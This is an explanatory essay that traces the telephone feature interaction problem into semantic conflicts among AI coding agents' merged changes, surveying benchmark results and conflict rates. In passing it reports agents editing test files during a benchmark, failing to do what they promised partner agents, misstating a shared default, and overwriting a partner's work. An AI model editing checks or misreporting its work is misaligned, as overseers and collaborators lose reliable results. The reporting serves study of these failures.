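# Feature interactions in telephone systems and the safe combination of changes made by AI agents

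## What is the feature interaction problem?

Feature interaction is a problem in software engineering in which two additions to a system each work alone, but one changes how the other behaves when both are present. Telephone engineers have studied it since the 1980s and were among the first to meet it on a large scale, because telephone companies sold hundreds of optional extras on top of one basic service. A similar problem now occurs in ordinary programming, where AI models make many changes to the same code. The combined changes can fail even if each one passes its own checks.

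A feature is an optional increment of functionality added to a base system. (In machine learning, the word means a property of the data.) In a telephone network, for example, call forwarding is a feature added to the base system of making and receiving calls. Braithwaite and Atlee (1994), in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, add that a feature cannot operate by itself, so every feature has to interact with something that already exists.

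### From wiring to programs

Before the 1960s, a telephone exchange's wiring determined its services. One such service was the hunting group, in which a call to a busy line tries the business's next line. In an electromechanical exchange, the wires fixed the order, usually upwards through a block of consecutive numbers, so a call that started at the third line could not hunt back to the first. In 1965 the Bell System, then the main American telephone company, opened an exchange at Succasunna, New Jersey, where a stored program controlled the switch, the No. 1 ESS. The hunting order was held in memory and could be any sequence. According to the Bell Laboratories Record (1965), the company added a new service by changing program cards, whereas an older exchange needed extensive rewiring.

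Two hundred Succasunna customers tried five such services, including short codes for frequently called numbers, three-way conversations and the transfer of incoming calls to a friend's telephone. The Bell Laboratories Record forecast that companies could add features "almost without limit". The limit it considered was the switch's capacity to process calls, which new features seldom reduced.

Customers bought these services, and call waiting became the most popular, according to *1A Voice Storage System* (1982), a Bell Labs paper on the next round of services. *Stored Program Controlled Network* (1982), another Bell Labs paper, reported that the No. 1 ESS and its successor served nearly half of Bell subscribers. In *Functional Paleontology*, Antón and Potts (2000) tabulated every named service in the Atlanta telephone directories from 1950 to 1999 to see how the offerings grew from the customer's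 point of view. New services arrived in bursts, including one in 1980 that brought speed calling, three-way calling, call forwarding and call waiting, and one in 1989 that brought call blocking and call tracing. Some features made sense only as responses to earlier ones. For example, Caller ID displays the caller's number, line blocking hides it, and anonymous call rejection refuses calls from people who hide it.

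According to *Feature Interaction as a Satisfiability Problem* (Areces, Bouma and de Rijke, 1999), the phrase "feature interaction" seems to date from 1983, when Bellcore, the research company of the regional Bell telephone companies, published a comprehensive set of feature descriptions.

### One call, two features

Call waiting sounds a tone when a second call comes in and lets the subscriber put the first caller on hold to answer it. Call forwarding on busy sends a call to another number when the subscriber's line is busy. If a subscriber with both features is on the phone when a second call arrives, the call triggers both, but the switch cannot keep the call waiting and also forward it. Areces and colleagues observe that giving priority to one feature effectively disables the other.

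Neither feature has a bug. An engineer who tested call waiting on a line without forwarding would be right to pass it. *Feature interaction*, a review of the field by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), notes that companies usually developed and tested features in isolation.

The same review describes a harder case involving three people. Subscriber A has a screening feature that blocks outgoing calls to C, and subscriber B forwards calls to C when busy. When A calls B and B's line is busy, the switch connects A to C, which A's feature is supposed to prevent. If the switch did not forward the call, B's feature would fail instead. No subscriber has both features, so nobody could find the clash by inspecting one line at a time.

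Sometimes the shared resource is a single button. *On Feature Orientation and on Requirements Encapsulation Using Families of Requirements* (Bredereke, 2004) describes a Bell Canada calling card that let callers press "#" to end one call and start the next. Bredereke's voice mail at work required "#" after the mailbox number and again after the passcode, so anyone who called it with the card would cut off the call while logging in. Bell fixed this by making the card's feature respond only when the caller held "#" for at least two seconds.

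Engineers did look for such clashes. The Bell Labs paper *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989) describes the orderly way to do it: take a new feature, go through the existing ones, and decide what should happen for each pair. For example, automatic callback rings the caller back when a busy line becomes free. A caller may not use it on someone who has the call waiting feature, unless that person already has another call waiting. Manufacturers still publish the results of this kind of work. Avaya's *Interactions for Call Waiting Termination* (2012), a manual page, lists the conditions that switch call waiting off, including automatic callback.

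Checking features pair by pair works while the list is short. Bredereke reproduces the 38 features in the first standard set for the Intelligent Network, the industry's framework for adding services to switches. Those features form 703 pairs, and subscribers can choose any of about 275 billion subsets. Braithwaite and Atlee concluded that people could not compare the combinations by hand. They expected outside developers to worsen the problem because outsiders would not know the base system or the other features well. Deregulation then opened the networks to such developers. Calder and colleagues expected competing firms to keep the details of their services so private that nobody could know even which services existed.

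### The standard definition

There is a compact way to say what went wrong in these cases. Write B for the base system, F1 and F2 for two features, and ⊕ for composition, the act of putting parts together into one running system. A property φ is a statement about behaviour that is either true or false of a given system, and "⊨" means "satisfies". The definition in Calder and colleagues, with the base system written out, goes in three steps:

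1. The base system with the first feature does what that feature promises: B ⊕ F1 ⊨ φ1.
2. The base system with the second feature does what that one promises: B ⊕ F2 ⊨ φ2.
3. Put both in and ask whether both promises still hold: does B ⊕ F1 ⊕ F2 ⊨ φ1 ∧ φ2? If the answer is no, the features interact.

For call waiting, φ1 might read "whenever a call reaches the subscriber's busy line, the subscriber hears a tone and can take the call". For call forwarding, φ2 might read "whenever a call reaches the subscriber's busy line, the switch sends it to the chosen number". Each property holds when the subscriber has only that feature. When the subscriber has both, the same call cannot satisfy both properties, so their conjunction is false.

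The definition captures an interaction only if someone has written down a property that the interaction violates. In the three-person case, suppose φ1, the property for A's screening feature, is "A cannot dial C". The check passes because A never dialled C, even though A is talking to C. To expose the interaction, φ1 has to forbid A's calls from *reaching* C by any route, and the engineer who wrote the screening feature may have had no reason to think about routes.

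### Additions that undo what was true

Correct parts do not always make a correct whole. People naturally hope that they will, but we can state this hope precisely and see exactly where it fails.

An addition is monotonic if everything true of the system beforehand stays true afterwards. If all features were monotonic and the order of adding them made no difference, testing each feature alone would be enough. B ⊕ F1 satisfies φ1, and adding F2 could not make φ1 false. Likewise, B ⊕ F2 satisfies φ2, and adding F1 could not make φ2 false. Both properties would therefore hold in the combined system, so the answer at the third step of the definition would always be yes.

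Almost all telephone features are non-monotonic, meaning that adding one makes something previously true of the system false. Before call forwarding is added, a call to Bob's number rings Bob's telephone, but afterwards it may not. Bredereke points out that forwarding both prevents calls to the original destination and creates calls to a new one. It is therefore neither a pure extension nor a pure restriction of the old behaviour.

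Areces and colleagues modelled the telephone system in formal logic and found that adding even one feature could cause a contradiction. In their base system, a rule sets up a call when user u has a dial tone, user v is idle, and u dials v. They tried to add call screening by stating that someone on the subscriber's blacklist cannot establish a call to the subscriber. This contradicted the base rule, which applied to all callers, including those on the blacklist. To repair the model, they had to split the base rule in two, so that callers who are not on the list get through and those who are get a busy tone. They conclude that if the model of the base system is complete, adding a feature always contradicts it.

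This is why results from testing each feature separately may not hold once another feature is added. Suppose an engineer establishes that call waiting works in a system where a busy line has one possible consequence. Adding call forwarding changes what a busy line leads to, so the engineer would have to test call waiting again. Calder and colleagues judged that one of the main achievements of the formal work was recognising that additions are fundamentally non-monotonic, meaning that a new feature can make false something that was true of the system before.

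### Wanted interactions

Some feature interactions are helpful, according to Pamela Zave, who worked on telephone software at AT&T. Her *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) uses "feature interaction" for any way in which features modify or influence one another. She thought most of the literature was wrong to assume that interactions are always a nuisance, like the ones described so far.

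Zave's main example is a set of "busy treatments", features that handle a busy line, for example by forwarding the call or offering voice mail. Each treatment consists of an action, a condition under which it applies, and a priority. Under a special composition rule, when several conditions are true at once, the switch carries out only the action with the highest priority. Suppose forwarding has a higher priority than voice mail, and a call comes in when both conditions are true. The switch forwards the call and doesn't offer voice mail, although voice mail's own description specifies that it should.

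By the three-step definition this is an interaction, since B1's promise holds when B1 is used alone but fails when it is combined with B2. It is also exactly what the designers intended, because the priority rule lets them add a new treatment without editing the old ones. Without the rule, whoever adds B2 must change B1's condition from E1 to "E1 and not E2", and the next treatment would require more edits of the same sort. The formal check therefore flags behaviour that everyone wants. Rewriting B1's promise as "offer voice mail unless a higher treatment applies" would prevent this, but someone would first have to decide that the interaction is a good one.

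That decision can depend on facts outside the software. In another of Zave's cases, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, a call for Alice should go to Carol's telephone, because Bob is there. But if Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office, the call should not go to Carol, who is Bob's secretary and has nothing to do with Alice's calls. The features and their settings are the same in both situations, so an engineer who knew the code perfectly could predict where the call would go and still not know whether that was a fault.

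Some feature interactions are useful, so the aim cannot be to abolish them all. A system whose features never influenced one another could not have priorities between features or number blocking, which exists to interfere with Caller ID. Zave describes the task as detecting possible interactions, telling the good from the bad, preventing the bad and enabling the good. Telling the good from the bad seems the hardest of these to automate.

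### The same question about code

The definition does not mention telephones. In *What is a Feature Interaction?*, Thüm (2026) gives an example from 2012 in which two separately made phone apps, Skype and a baby monitor, interfered with each other. Thüm asks which of the roughly 3.5 million Android apps interact, where to document the interactions, and whom to blame for them. Similar questions apply to changes within the code of a large software project, and AI makes a growing number of those changes.

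A coding agent is an AI model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps to finish a task. A person might ask it to fix a bug or add a page to a website. The agent then searches the files, makes its edits, runs the program and corrects what fails. Several agents can work on the same project at once, each in its own copy of the code.

A version-control system, which stores the shared codebase and the history of its changes, combines the copies. An agent or a human programmer submits work as a pull request, a proposed change that others check before it is merged into the shared code. When two pull requests edit the same lines, the system cannot merge them automatically, and somebody has to choose what to keep. This is called a textual conflict, and it is at least visible. When they edit different lines, the system merges them whether or not the two changes make sense together.

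Most projects also have an automated test suite, a set of small programs that run parts of the code and check that the results are as expected. The suite typically runs on every pull request, and a failure blocks the merge.

A semantic conflict occurs when two changes merge without a textual conflict but break behaviour that held with each alone. Suppose an online shop has a function that returns the price of an order in dollars. One agent changes it to return cents, which avoids rounding errors, and updates every place that uses it. A second agent, working from a copy made before this change, adds a refund page that calls the function and treats the result as dollars. The tests pass on both copies, and the changes merge cleanly because they are in different files. After the merge, a customer who returns a $12 order gets $1,200. Running a test on the merged code would catch the error if the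 test computes a refund using the real function, but not if it substitutes a fixed price for the function.

This example closely fits the telephone definition. The shared code is B, the two pull requests are F1 and F2, and the test suite stands in for φ1 and φ2. The tests are a weak substitute because they check only some of the cases that a property covers. The change from dollars to cents is clearly non-monotonic, because it made the previously true statement "this function returns dollars" false.

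Combining code changes is easier in some ways than combining telephone features, and harder in others. Telephone features were optional, so engineers had to worry about every subset that subscribers might pick. A merged change is usually present for everyone, which leaves one current combination to test instead of billions. But a pull request can rewrite or delete any part of the base system, including the tests meant to protect it.

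Telephone researchers produced a large body of work on the causes of feature interactions and methods for handling them, including proofs before release, rules for settling conflicts in a running network, and architectures that limit how features can combine. Calder and colleagues admitted that most trials of these methods had used known interactions, although the goal was to find new ones. Can this work help predict or prevent the failures that arise from combining many agents' changes to one system, when each change is reasonable on its own?

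## Do changes made by AI agents pass alone and fail together?

Changes made by AI agents often pass alone and fail together in controlled experiments, at least when researchers choose tasks that are likely to interfere with each other. Almost nothing broke in the one experiment that used pairs of ordinary pull requests.

### A price that does not change

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) introduces STALE, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models) built to isolate this kind of failure. The paper's opening example is a program that reads and writes prices in a database. Agent A makes it faster by adding a cache, which keeps a copy in memory of every price that someone has looked up. A cached copy goes out of date when the price changes, so A also edits the existing update function to delete the copy. Agent B, working from the original code, adds a function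 that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database.

Each patch, or set of edits, works alone, and the two merge without a textual conflict. The merged program then behaves like this:

1. Someone looks up item x. The program reads 100 from the database and caches it.
2. The owner uses B's function to cut the price to 80. The database now holds 80, but the cache still holds 100.
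3. Someone looks up x again and gets 100.

A's patch is non-monotonic because, once it was applied, writing a new price to the database was no longer enough to change the price that people saw. A accounted for the only function that wrote prices at the time and could not have known about B's. A test could easily miss the fault. If the test sets a price in bulk and then reads that price for the first time, the cache is empty and the answer is correct.

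To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues run one set of tests on the code with A's patch, on the code with B's patch, and on the code with both. Write F_A, F_B and F_AB for the sets of tests that fail each time. The interference count is

Δ = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

which is the number of tests that pass with each patch alone and fail with the two combined. This is the telephone definition with tests in place of properties: the two single-patch runs are its first two steps, and the merged run is the third. The team merges exactly the same patches that it tested alone, so random differences between two runs of an agent cannot look like an interaction. Δ does not count bugs, because one fault can make several tests fail.

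The published formula is stricter than the telephone definition because it requires every test to pass with each patch alone, even a test of something that only the other patch adds. A test of B's bulk updates fails with A's patch alone, because A's patch doesn't include B's function. Read literally, the formula therefore excludes the test that would expose the wrong price. The team seems to have applied it more loosely in at least some experiments, because they counted failures in code that only one of the patches contained.

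### Planted changes and real ones

For the synthetic tasks, the team added four small helper functions to Django, a Python framework for building websites. An agent wrote code that called the helpers while a script changed up to four of them by renaming them, adding a required argument or changing the type of result they returned. With renames and required arguments, an agent that could not see the change had exactly one failure per changed helper in every trial, and an agent that saw the finished change first had none. Across all the synthetic tasks, a message of about 130 tokens (words or pieces of words) describing the change cut the average number of failures from 2.50 to 0.04.

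The team then made the same kinds of change to 12 helpers that Django already had. One of them, `phone2numeric`, converts the letters in a telephone number to digits. The script renamed it while GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote a new function that strips out spaces and hyphens and then calls the helper by its old name. The patches merged cleanly, but the new function crashed because the old name was gone. The changes interfered in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When the agent received a message describing the other change, 89 of the 108 runs (82%) succeeded. Some of the rest failed because the agent read about a new required argument and edited the helper itself, which caused a textual conflict.

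A rate as high as 97% is to be expected, because the script removed or altered something the agent had been told to use, and the agent could not have known about the change. The 82% is more informative, since it suggests that most of these failures come from missing information rather than an inability to write compatible code. But the messages were complete and accurate descriptions of finished work. Two agents working at the same time may have only half-formed plans to share, and Xia and colleagues did not test messages describing such plans.

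To find out whether ordinary work contains such clashes, the team collected 685 merged Django pull requests and formed 4,262 pairs that edited at least one file in common. It dropped pairs that had textual conflicts or could not start from the same version of the code, which left 417 pairs. Agents then did the two tasks in each pair separately, in 834 runs.

A grading error caused nearly all of the apparent interference in the first results, which had shown much of it. The team had run each patch alone against only the tests for its own task, but had run the merged code against the tests for both. If B's patch breaks a test for A's task, this method first detects the failure after the merge, so it looks like an interaction even though A's patch didn't contribute to it. Some agents had also edited the test files. After the team discarded those edits and ran the full set of tests every time,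 only one of the 834 runs showed interference, in one test. Any project that runs selected tests on each pull request and the whole suite after merging could make the same mistake.

Xia and colleagues suggest that few changes failed together because the original developers and reviewers had already made these changes compatible. That is probably part of the reason, but the agents wrote new patches that nobody had reviewed, so the earlier review could only have affected the choice of tasks, their descriptions and the tests. Another reason may be that most pairs of changes to the same file do not depend on each other.

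The strict formula may also have hidden some cases. A task's tests fail until somebody does that task, so most of them would fail with only the other patch present. If the team applied the formula literally, it would have discarded most of the tests, and the count would have been close to zero whatever the agents wrote. However, in one check that does not depend on the formula, the team found that the original human patches in the pairs it examined passed their tests after merging.

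Constructed tasks can show that a failure is possible, what causes it and whether a remedy works, but not how common it is. That also depends on what share of pairs of changes rely on the same thing. If one pair in a thousand did, a 97% failure rate among those pairs would mean about one failure per thousand pairs overall.

### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could message each other while they worked. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source projects in four programming languages. Each task has two features that a team might plausibly want at the same time. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote joint solutions that pass the tests for every feature, so every task can be solved. They chose features that overlap, and in 77% of the tasks the correct solutions for the two features conflict when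 merged.

In the paired condition, each agent gets one feature and its own copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues merge the two copies, resolve simple textual conflicts with software, and run the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features. They report that pairs succeeded about 25% of the time with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, roughly half the solo rate. GPT-5 succeeded on 183 tasks in pairs and 315 alone, and Claude succeeded on 168 in pairs and 307 alone.

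The same model wrote the code in both conditions, so a lack of programming skill cannot explain the gap. But besides not needing to coordinate, the solo agent could run the program with both features in it, whereas the paired agents worked in separate copies and never saw the merged code. Part of the gap may therefore come from the pairs' inability to test the features together rather than from bad teamwork.

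Messages reduced textual conflicts. Under an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 13.9% of tasks without messages and 20.4% with them. But after software resolved the simpler conflicts, the pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks with or without messages. No model succeeded significantly more often with messages, though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by separating agreement on where to edit from agreement on what the code should mean. Agents were fairly good at agreeing on where to edit. When they sent a plan in the first turn, 29.4% of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. They were much worse at agreeing on what the code should mean.

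In one task, two agents each had to add an option to a function in Jinja, a tool for generating web pages. The function groups items, such as users by city. The first agent's option set whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. By default they should count as the same, to match Jinja's existing sort function. The second agent's option reversed the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same line of code, and the agents exchanged ten messages, over 3,000 words in all, mostly about line numbers. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both options itself, and reported that "CA" and "ca" would count as different by default. The first agent had stated the correct default, but neither agent noticed the disagreement.

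The researchers also read 50 failed runs for causes. They attributed 42% to an agent that had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's work did not exist, and 32% to agents that did not do what they had promised. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which an agent warned its partner not to add a section of code because that would cause a merge conflict. The partner answered that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. According to Khatua and colleagues, the merged code kept the partner's version, which was wrong.

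On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each agent adds another feature that has to work. If two agents succeed independently, a joint rate of 68.6% means that each succeeds about 83% of the time. Three such agents would all succeed 57% of the time, and four would all succeed 47% of the time. The actual rates were lower, so each extra agent seems to have made the others' work more likely to fail. However, the sample is small, and there is no comparison with one agent building three or four features.

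Newer models may cope better with larger teams. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests how agents plan simulated physical tasks together. Average success fell only from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, and strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable. Those agents were not editing a shared codebase, so the result may not apply to code changes. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026) extends the testing of code changes from pairs of pull requests to whole queues.

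### Has the gap closed?

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, tested a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 47 of the CooperBench pairs. One agent solved 26, and two agents in the benchmark's standard setup still solved half as many, 13. Their system, Relic, lets agents propose rules for working together, which software then enforces. A rule might require a second agent to review any change to an interface (the names, inputs and outputs that other code relies on to use a function). Two agents using Relic solved 28. The lead of two over the single agent could easily be chance, but the improvement from 13 to 28 is large.

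Du and colleagues also judged 183 of the original 652 pairs to be broken and left them out of their run on the full benchmark. Unsolvable tasks lower the scores of both paired agents and solo agents, so the original percentages are probably too low, though the ratio between them may be about right.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to everyday development, in which two people each give an agent a task without knowing about the other. In some pairs, both tasks require changes to the same code. For example, one person wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, the other wants it in descending order, and both agents rewrite the same line. The researchers kept such a pair only if correct separate solutions failed when merged and a single solution could satisfy both requests.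 In other pairs, the tasks have to share an interface. One agent might write a lookup function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects the function to return a dictionary.

Agents that did not know about each other did badly on tasks that needed the same code. Pairs using Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 16% of these tasks, compared with 62% for one agent doing both agents' work. On tasks with a shared interface, pairs succeeded on 57% and the single agent on 86%. Telling each agent that the other existed made no significant difference. With the best messaging setup, pairs succeeded on 32% of the same-code tasks and 77% of the shared-interface tasks. Three open-weight models showed the same broad pattern.

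| Benchmark | Model | One agent, both tasks | Two agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperBench | GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| CooperBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| CooperBench, 47 pairs | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 28% |
| ParallACT (Mediratta and colleagues), same code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 32% |
| ParallACT, shared interface | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 77% |

The benchmarks differ, so the table does not show a trend over time. It suggests that recent models lose fairly little when the agents only have to agree on an interface, but still lose about half when both agents have to rewrite the same code. Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, and the gap may have narrowed since.

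Letting one agent finish before the other started closed most of the gap. Success rose from 16% to 54% on the tasks that needed the same code, at about the same cost. The models and the tasks were the same, so the difficulty seems to have been mainly that agents working in parallel could not see each other's changes. But taking turns works poorly for large projects, because hundreds of developers cannot all wait for each other.

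Seeing more of the other agent's work did not always help. The second agent overwrote the first one's work in 30% of hand-offs when it could read the history of the edits as well as the resulting code, up from 15%. Judging by the transcripts, the agents seem to have compared the earlier edits with their own task, taken them for incorrect attempts at it, and replaced them.

Better tests for each separate task did not solve the problem either. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent the hidden tests for its own task, pairs of agents still succeeded on only 38% of the tasks that needed the same code. A single agent given the tests for both tasks succeeded on 98%.

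Many of these failures would be visible to a developer. On the tasks that needed the same code, 58% of the failures involved two patches that each passed their own tests but did not work in any merged form, and 98% of those produced a textual conflict. The tasks with a shared interface are more worrying. In 53% of their failures, the patches merged cleanly and broke only because they did not match in a name, an argument or the shape of the data. Like the mix-up between dollars and cents, such an error stays hidden until a test or a customer triggers it.

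### One change after another

Agents can also interfere with each other when they work in sequence, because each one starts from the code the last one left. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 chains of real bug fixes, nearly all three bugs long, from 54 Python projects. In one condition, the agent fixes each bug in code where human developers have already fixed the earlier ones. In another, it builds on the same model's earlier fixes. Averaged over seven models, success per bug fell from 58.9% with human fixes to 36.5% with the model's own.

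GPT-5.5 fixed a smaller share of the bugs at each step in the chain, with 62.5% of the first bugs fixed, 40.5% of the second and 28.2% of the third. The same model fixed 75.9% of the third bugs when it started from human fixes, so the later bugs were not harder.

Jin and colleagues then looked at 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of them (48%), the model could fix the bug when it started from human fixes, so they attributed these failures to the code left by the earlier patches. In 40% of those 318 cases, or about a fifth of the 663, the new fix broke something that had previously worked.

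The usual cause of failure was an omission. When the team could trace a failure to a single shared file, the earlier patch had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In one chain, the human fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A later test failed, although the agent had made the right change to the file in question.

Not all of these failures are feature interactions. The team left unsuccessful patches in place, so the earlier fix may have failed its own tests, and then the first part of the telephone definition was never met. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that some tests require details that no bug report mentions.

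Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, used longer chains, of 3 to 11 pull requests. On a subset of 80 pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 66.25% when it started each one from clean, human-written code, and 43.75% when its own earlier work stayed in place. GPT-5.2's completion rate fell less, from 56.25% to 48.75%.

These agents also kept their memory of earlier tasks, which seems to have caused many of their failures. Another AI model sorted 45 of Claude's failures by cause and attributed 20 to working on an earlier task instead of the current one. In one case, Claude was supposed to fix a bug in how pandas, a data analysis library, handles nested data, but it mistook passing test results from an earlier request for its current instructions and implemented the earlier feature again. A falling score along a chain is therefore weak evidence that the changes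 themselves interact.

Newer models still struggle with long sequences of changes. In the benchmark SlopCodeBench, agents build up programs over a total of 196 steps. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for it, GPT-6 Astra solved 31.6% of the steps when each was scored in isolation, and 16.3% under a strict count. If the strict count adds the tests from earlier steps, as the labels suggest, then about half of the steps that met their new requirements failed tests from earlier steps.

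Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, let agents revise their work after feedback. The strongest of 12 models completed 72.1% of the tasks. Across all the models, agents fixed only 15.4% of failed stages within two corrections, and some repairs broke working features. The best model in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), another benchmark of dependent steps, solved only 18.5% of whole tasks. That figure is weak evidence about interactions, because the benchmark does not yet compare each step with the same step started from correct code.

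Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the most ambitious project of this kind. 16 agents at Anthropic worked in parallel on a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run, and no human wrote code alongside them. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. Their compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for three types of processor. Many agents can therefore combine their changes into a large working program.

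Carlini reports that new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked before, but does not say what share of the changes did so. The problem grew towards the end of the project, so Carlini added automatic checks that tested new changes against the existing functions.

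## How often do changes collide in real codebases?

Textual conflicts are common in real projects. When researchers merged pairs of pull requests that the same AI agent had open at the same time, about one pair in five conflicted. Far fewer studies count changes that merge cleanly and then fail. The best figures predate coding agents. In three open-source projects, about 9% of clean merges failed to build or failed a test.

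### Text, build and behaviour

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, distinguish three layers at which two changes can collide. The text layer covers textual conflicts, including those where one change edits a file that the other deletes. In the build layer, the text merges but the combined code does not compile, meaning the computer cannot turn it into a program that runs. In the behaviour layer, the combined program runs but does the wrong thing, as in the mix-up between dollars and cents.

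Where an error shows up depends partly on the programming language. Suppose one change adds a required argument to a function, and another calls the function the old way. In Java, the compiler rejects the merged code, so this is a build conflict. Python has no such check, so the program crashes only when that call runs. For this reason, the failures Xia and colleagues produced with Django's helper functions appeared only in tests, although a strict compiler would have caught most of them.

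Textual conflicts are the easiest to count, because a researcher needs only the two versions and their last common version. To count build conflicts, the researcher must also install the right tools and libraries for old versions of each project. Counting behavioural conflicts requires all of this plus tests that exercise both changes together. Even then the count is a minimum, because a conflict that no test covers goes undetected.

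Xu and colleagues measured conflicts only in the text layer, and correctly call their rates a lower bound on all conflicts. The rates don't indicate how many more conflicts the other two layers would add.

### Agents' changes and the shared code

The largest count comes from Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*. They used AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents submitted on GitHub. They took the 142,652 that were still open or had been closed without merging, and tried to merge each one into the shared code. For closed pull requests, they used the shared code as it stood at closing. They could test 107,026, of which 29,609 (27.67%) had textual conflicts.

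This rate comes from a sample with no merged pull requests, although Xu and colleagues describe it as the rate for every agent pull request. Ogenrwot and Businge left merged ones out because Git, the version-control system, does not record conflicts that someone resolved before merging. Their sample is about 15% of AIDev, so if no pull request outside it had conflicted, the rate for the whole collection would be about 4%. The true rate is presumably higher, since developers must have resolved some conflicts before merging.

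OpenAI's Codex had conflicts in 32% of its pull requests, Claude Code in 26%, Devin in 23%, Cursor in 20% and GitHub Copilot in 15%. Ogenrwot and Businge suggest that projects adapt their workflows to the agent they use. But projects merge some agents' work much more often than others', so the unmerged pull requests are a different kind of sample for each agent.

Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, give merge rates for 8,106 bug fixes by the same five agents. Projects had left 18% of Codex's fixes and 58% of Copilot's unmerged. Multiplying these shares by the conflict rates gives estimated conflict rates of about 6% across all Codex pull requests and 9% across all Copilot ones, reversing their order. This estimate is rough because it applies figures for bug fixes to all kinds of change and ignores conflicts in merged work.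 Still, the published ranking is poor evidence that one agent causes more conflicts than another.

Larger changes conflicted more often, up to a point. Ogenrwot and Businge sorted the pull requests into ten groups by lines added and deleted. In the group with a median of 2 lines, 9.9% conflicted. The rate was nearly 30% at 25 lines and levelled off at 32–33% between 46 and 185 lines. It fell slightly for the largest changes.

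Ogenrwot and Businge recommend controlling the size of changes. By their figures, though, splitting a 180-line change into 25-line pieces would hardly lower the conflict rate for each piece, and there would be about seven pieces to merge. Only very small changes had a clearly lower rate. That may be partly because of what they contain, such as a spelling correction in a file that nobody else is editing.

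The median conflicting pull request had conflicts in two files, which is manageable. A few pull requests with very large conflicts raised the average to 4.36 files and 540 lines.

### Two agents' changes at the same time

A conflict with the shared code can involve anyone's earlier work. Xu and colleagues studied how often agents' unfinished changes collide with each other, using a smaller part of AIDev with 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents were much weaker than today's.

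Agents were already working in parallel then. Of the pull requests, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same repository. In 99.5% of these pairs, both pull requests came from the same product, such as Codex.

Xu and colleagues took one same-agent pair from each of 625 repositories, because ten busy repositories supplied 91.4% of the 580,913 pairs and would have dominated a simple random sample. They added one different-agent pair from each of the 122 repositories that had any, for a total of 747 pairs. They could attempt to merge 716. Textual conflicts occurred in 119 of 601 same-agent pairs (19.8%) and 48 of 115 different-agent pairs (41.7%).

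In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), the same three researchers rejected the conclusion that agents conflict more because they come from different companies. In the 60 repositories that had both kinds of pair, 26 pairs of different agents conflicted and 17 same-agent pairs did, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.078). Same-agent pairs conflicted 28% of the time in these repositories, compared with 20% in the full sample. Projects that use several agents may have more conflicts whichever agents are involved.

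Competing edits accounted for only 57.6% of the 1,646 files in conflict. In another 26.8%, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted or moved, and in 15.1%, both had created a file with the same name but different contents.

Nearly half of the conflicts were not what they seemed. In 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, the two pull requests had not edited any file in common. Subramanian and colleagues explain this by the way Git merges, which an example makes clearer:

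1. On Monday, agent A starts work and edits the file that calculates tax.
2. On Tuesday, a developer merges another change to the same lines of that file.
3. On Wednesday, agent B starts from the newer code and edits only the login page.

Git compares both branches with Monday's code, the last version they share. B never edited the tax file, but B's branch includes Tuesday's change to it. That change conflicts with A's, so Git reports a conflict between A and B.

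Subramanian and colleagues tested the explanation by applying each agent's own edits to the last shared version. They could do this for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. The test failed for technical reasons on the other 31, so those pairs are not evidence either way. If all 79 had the same cause, the agents' own edits collided in at most 88 of the 716 pairs, or 12%. Someone still has to resolve the other conflicts, but they can do so by updating an old branch, without any negotiation between the two agents.

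Only 7.38% of the 577,045 pairs touched any of the same files, and a third of those shared only documentation, settings and similar files. A few busy repositories dominate these figures too.

Changes to different files can still duplicate each other. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% had no edited file in common. Some of these pairs may be two attempts at the same job in different places. A project that merged both could end up with two refund pages or two caches, and Git would not report a conflict.

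### Why projects turn agents' changes down

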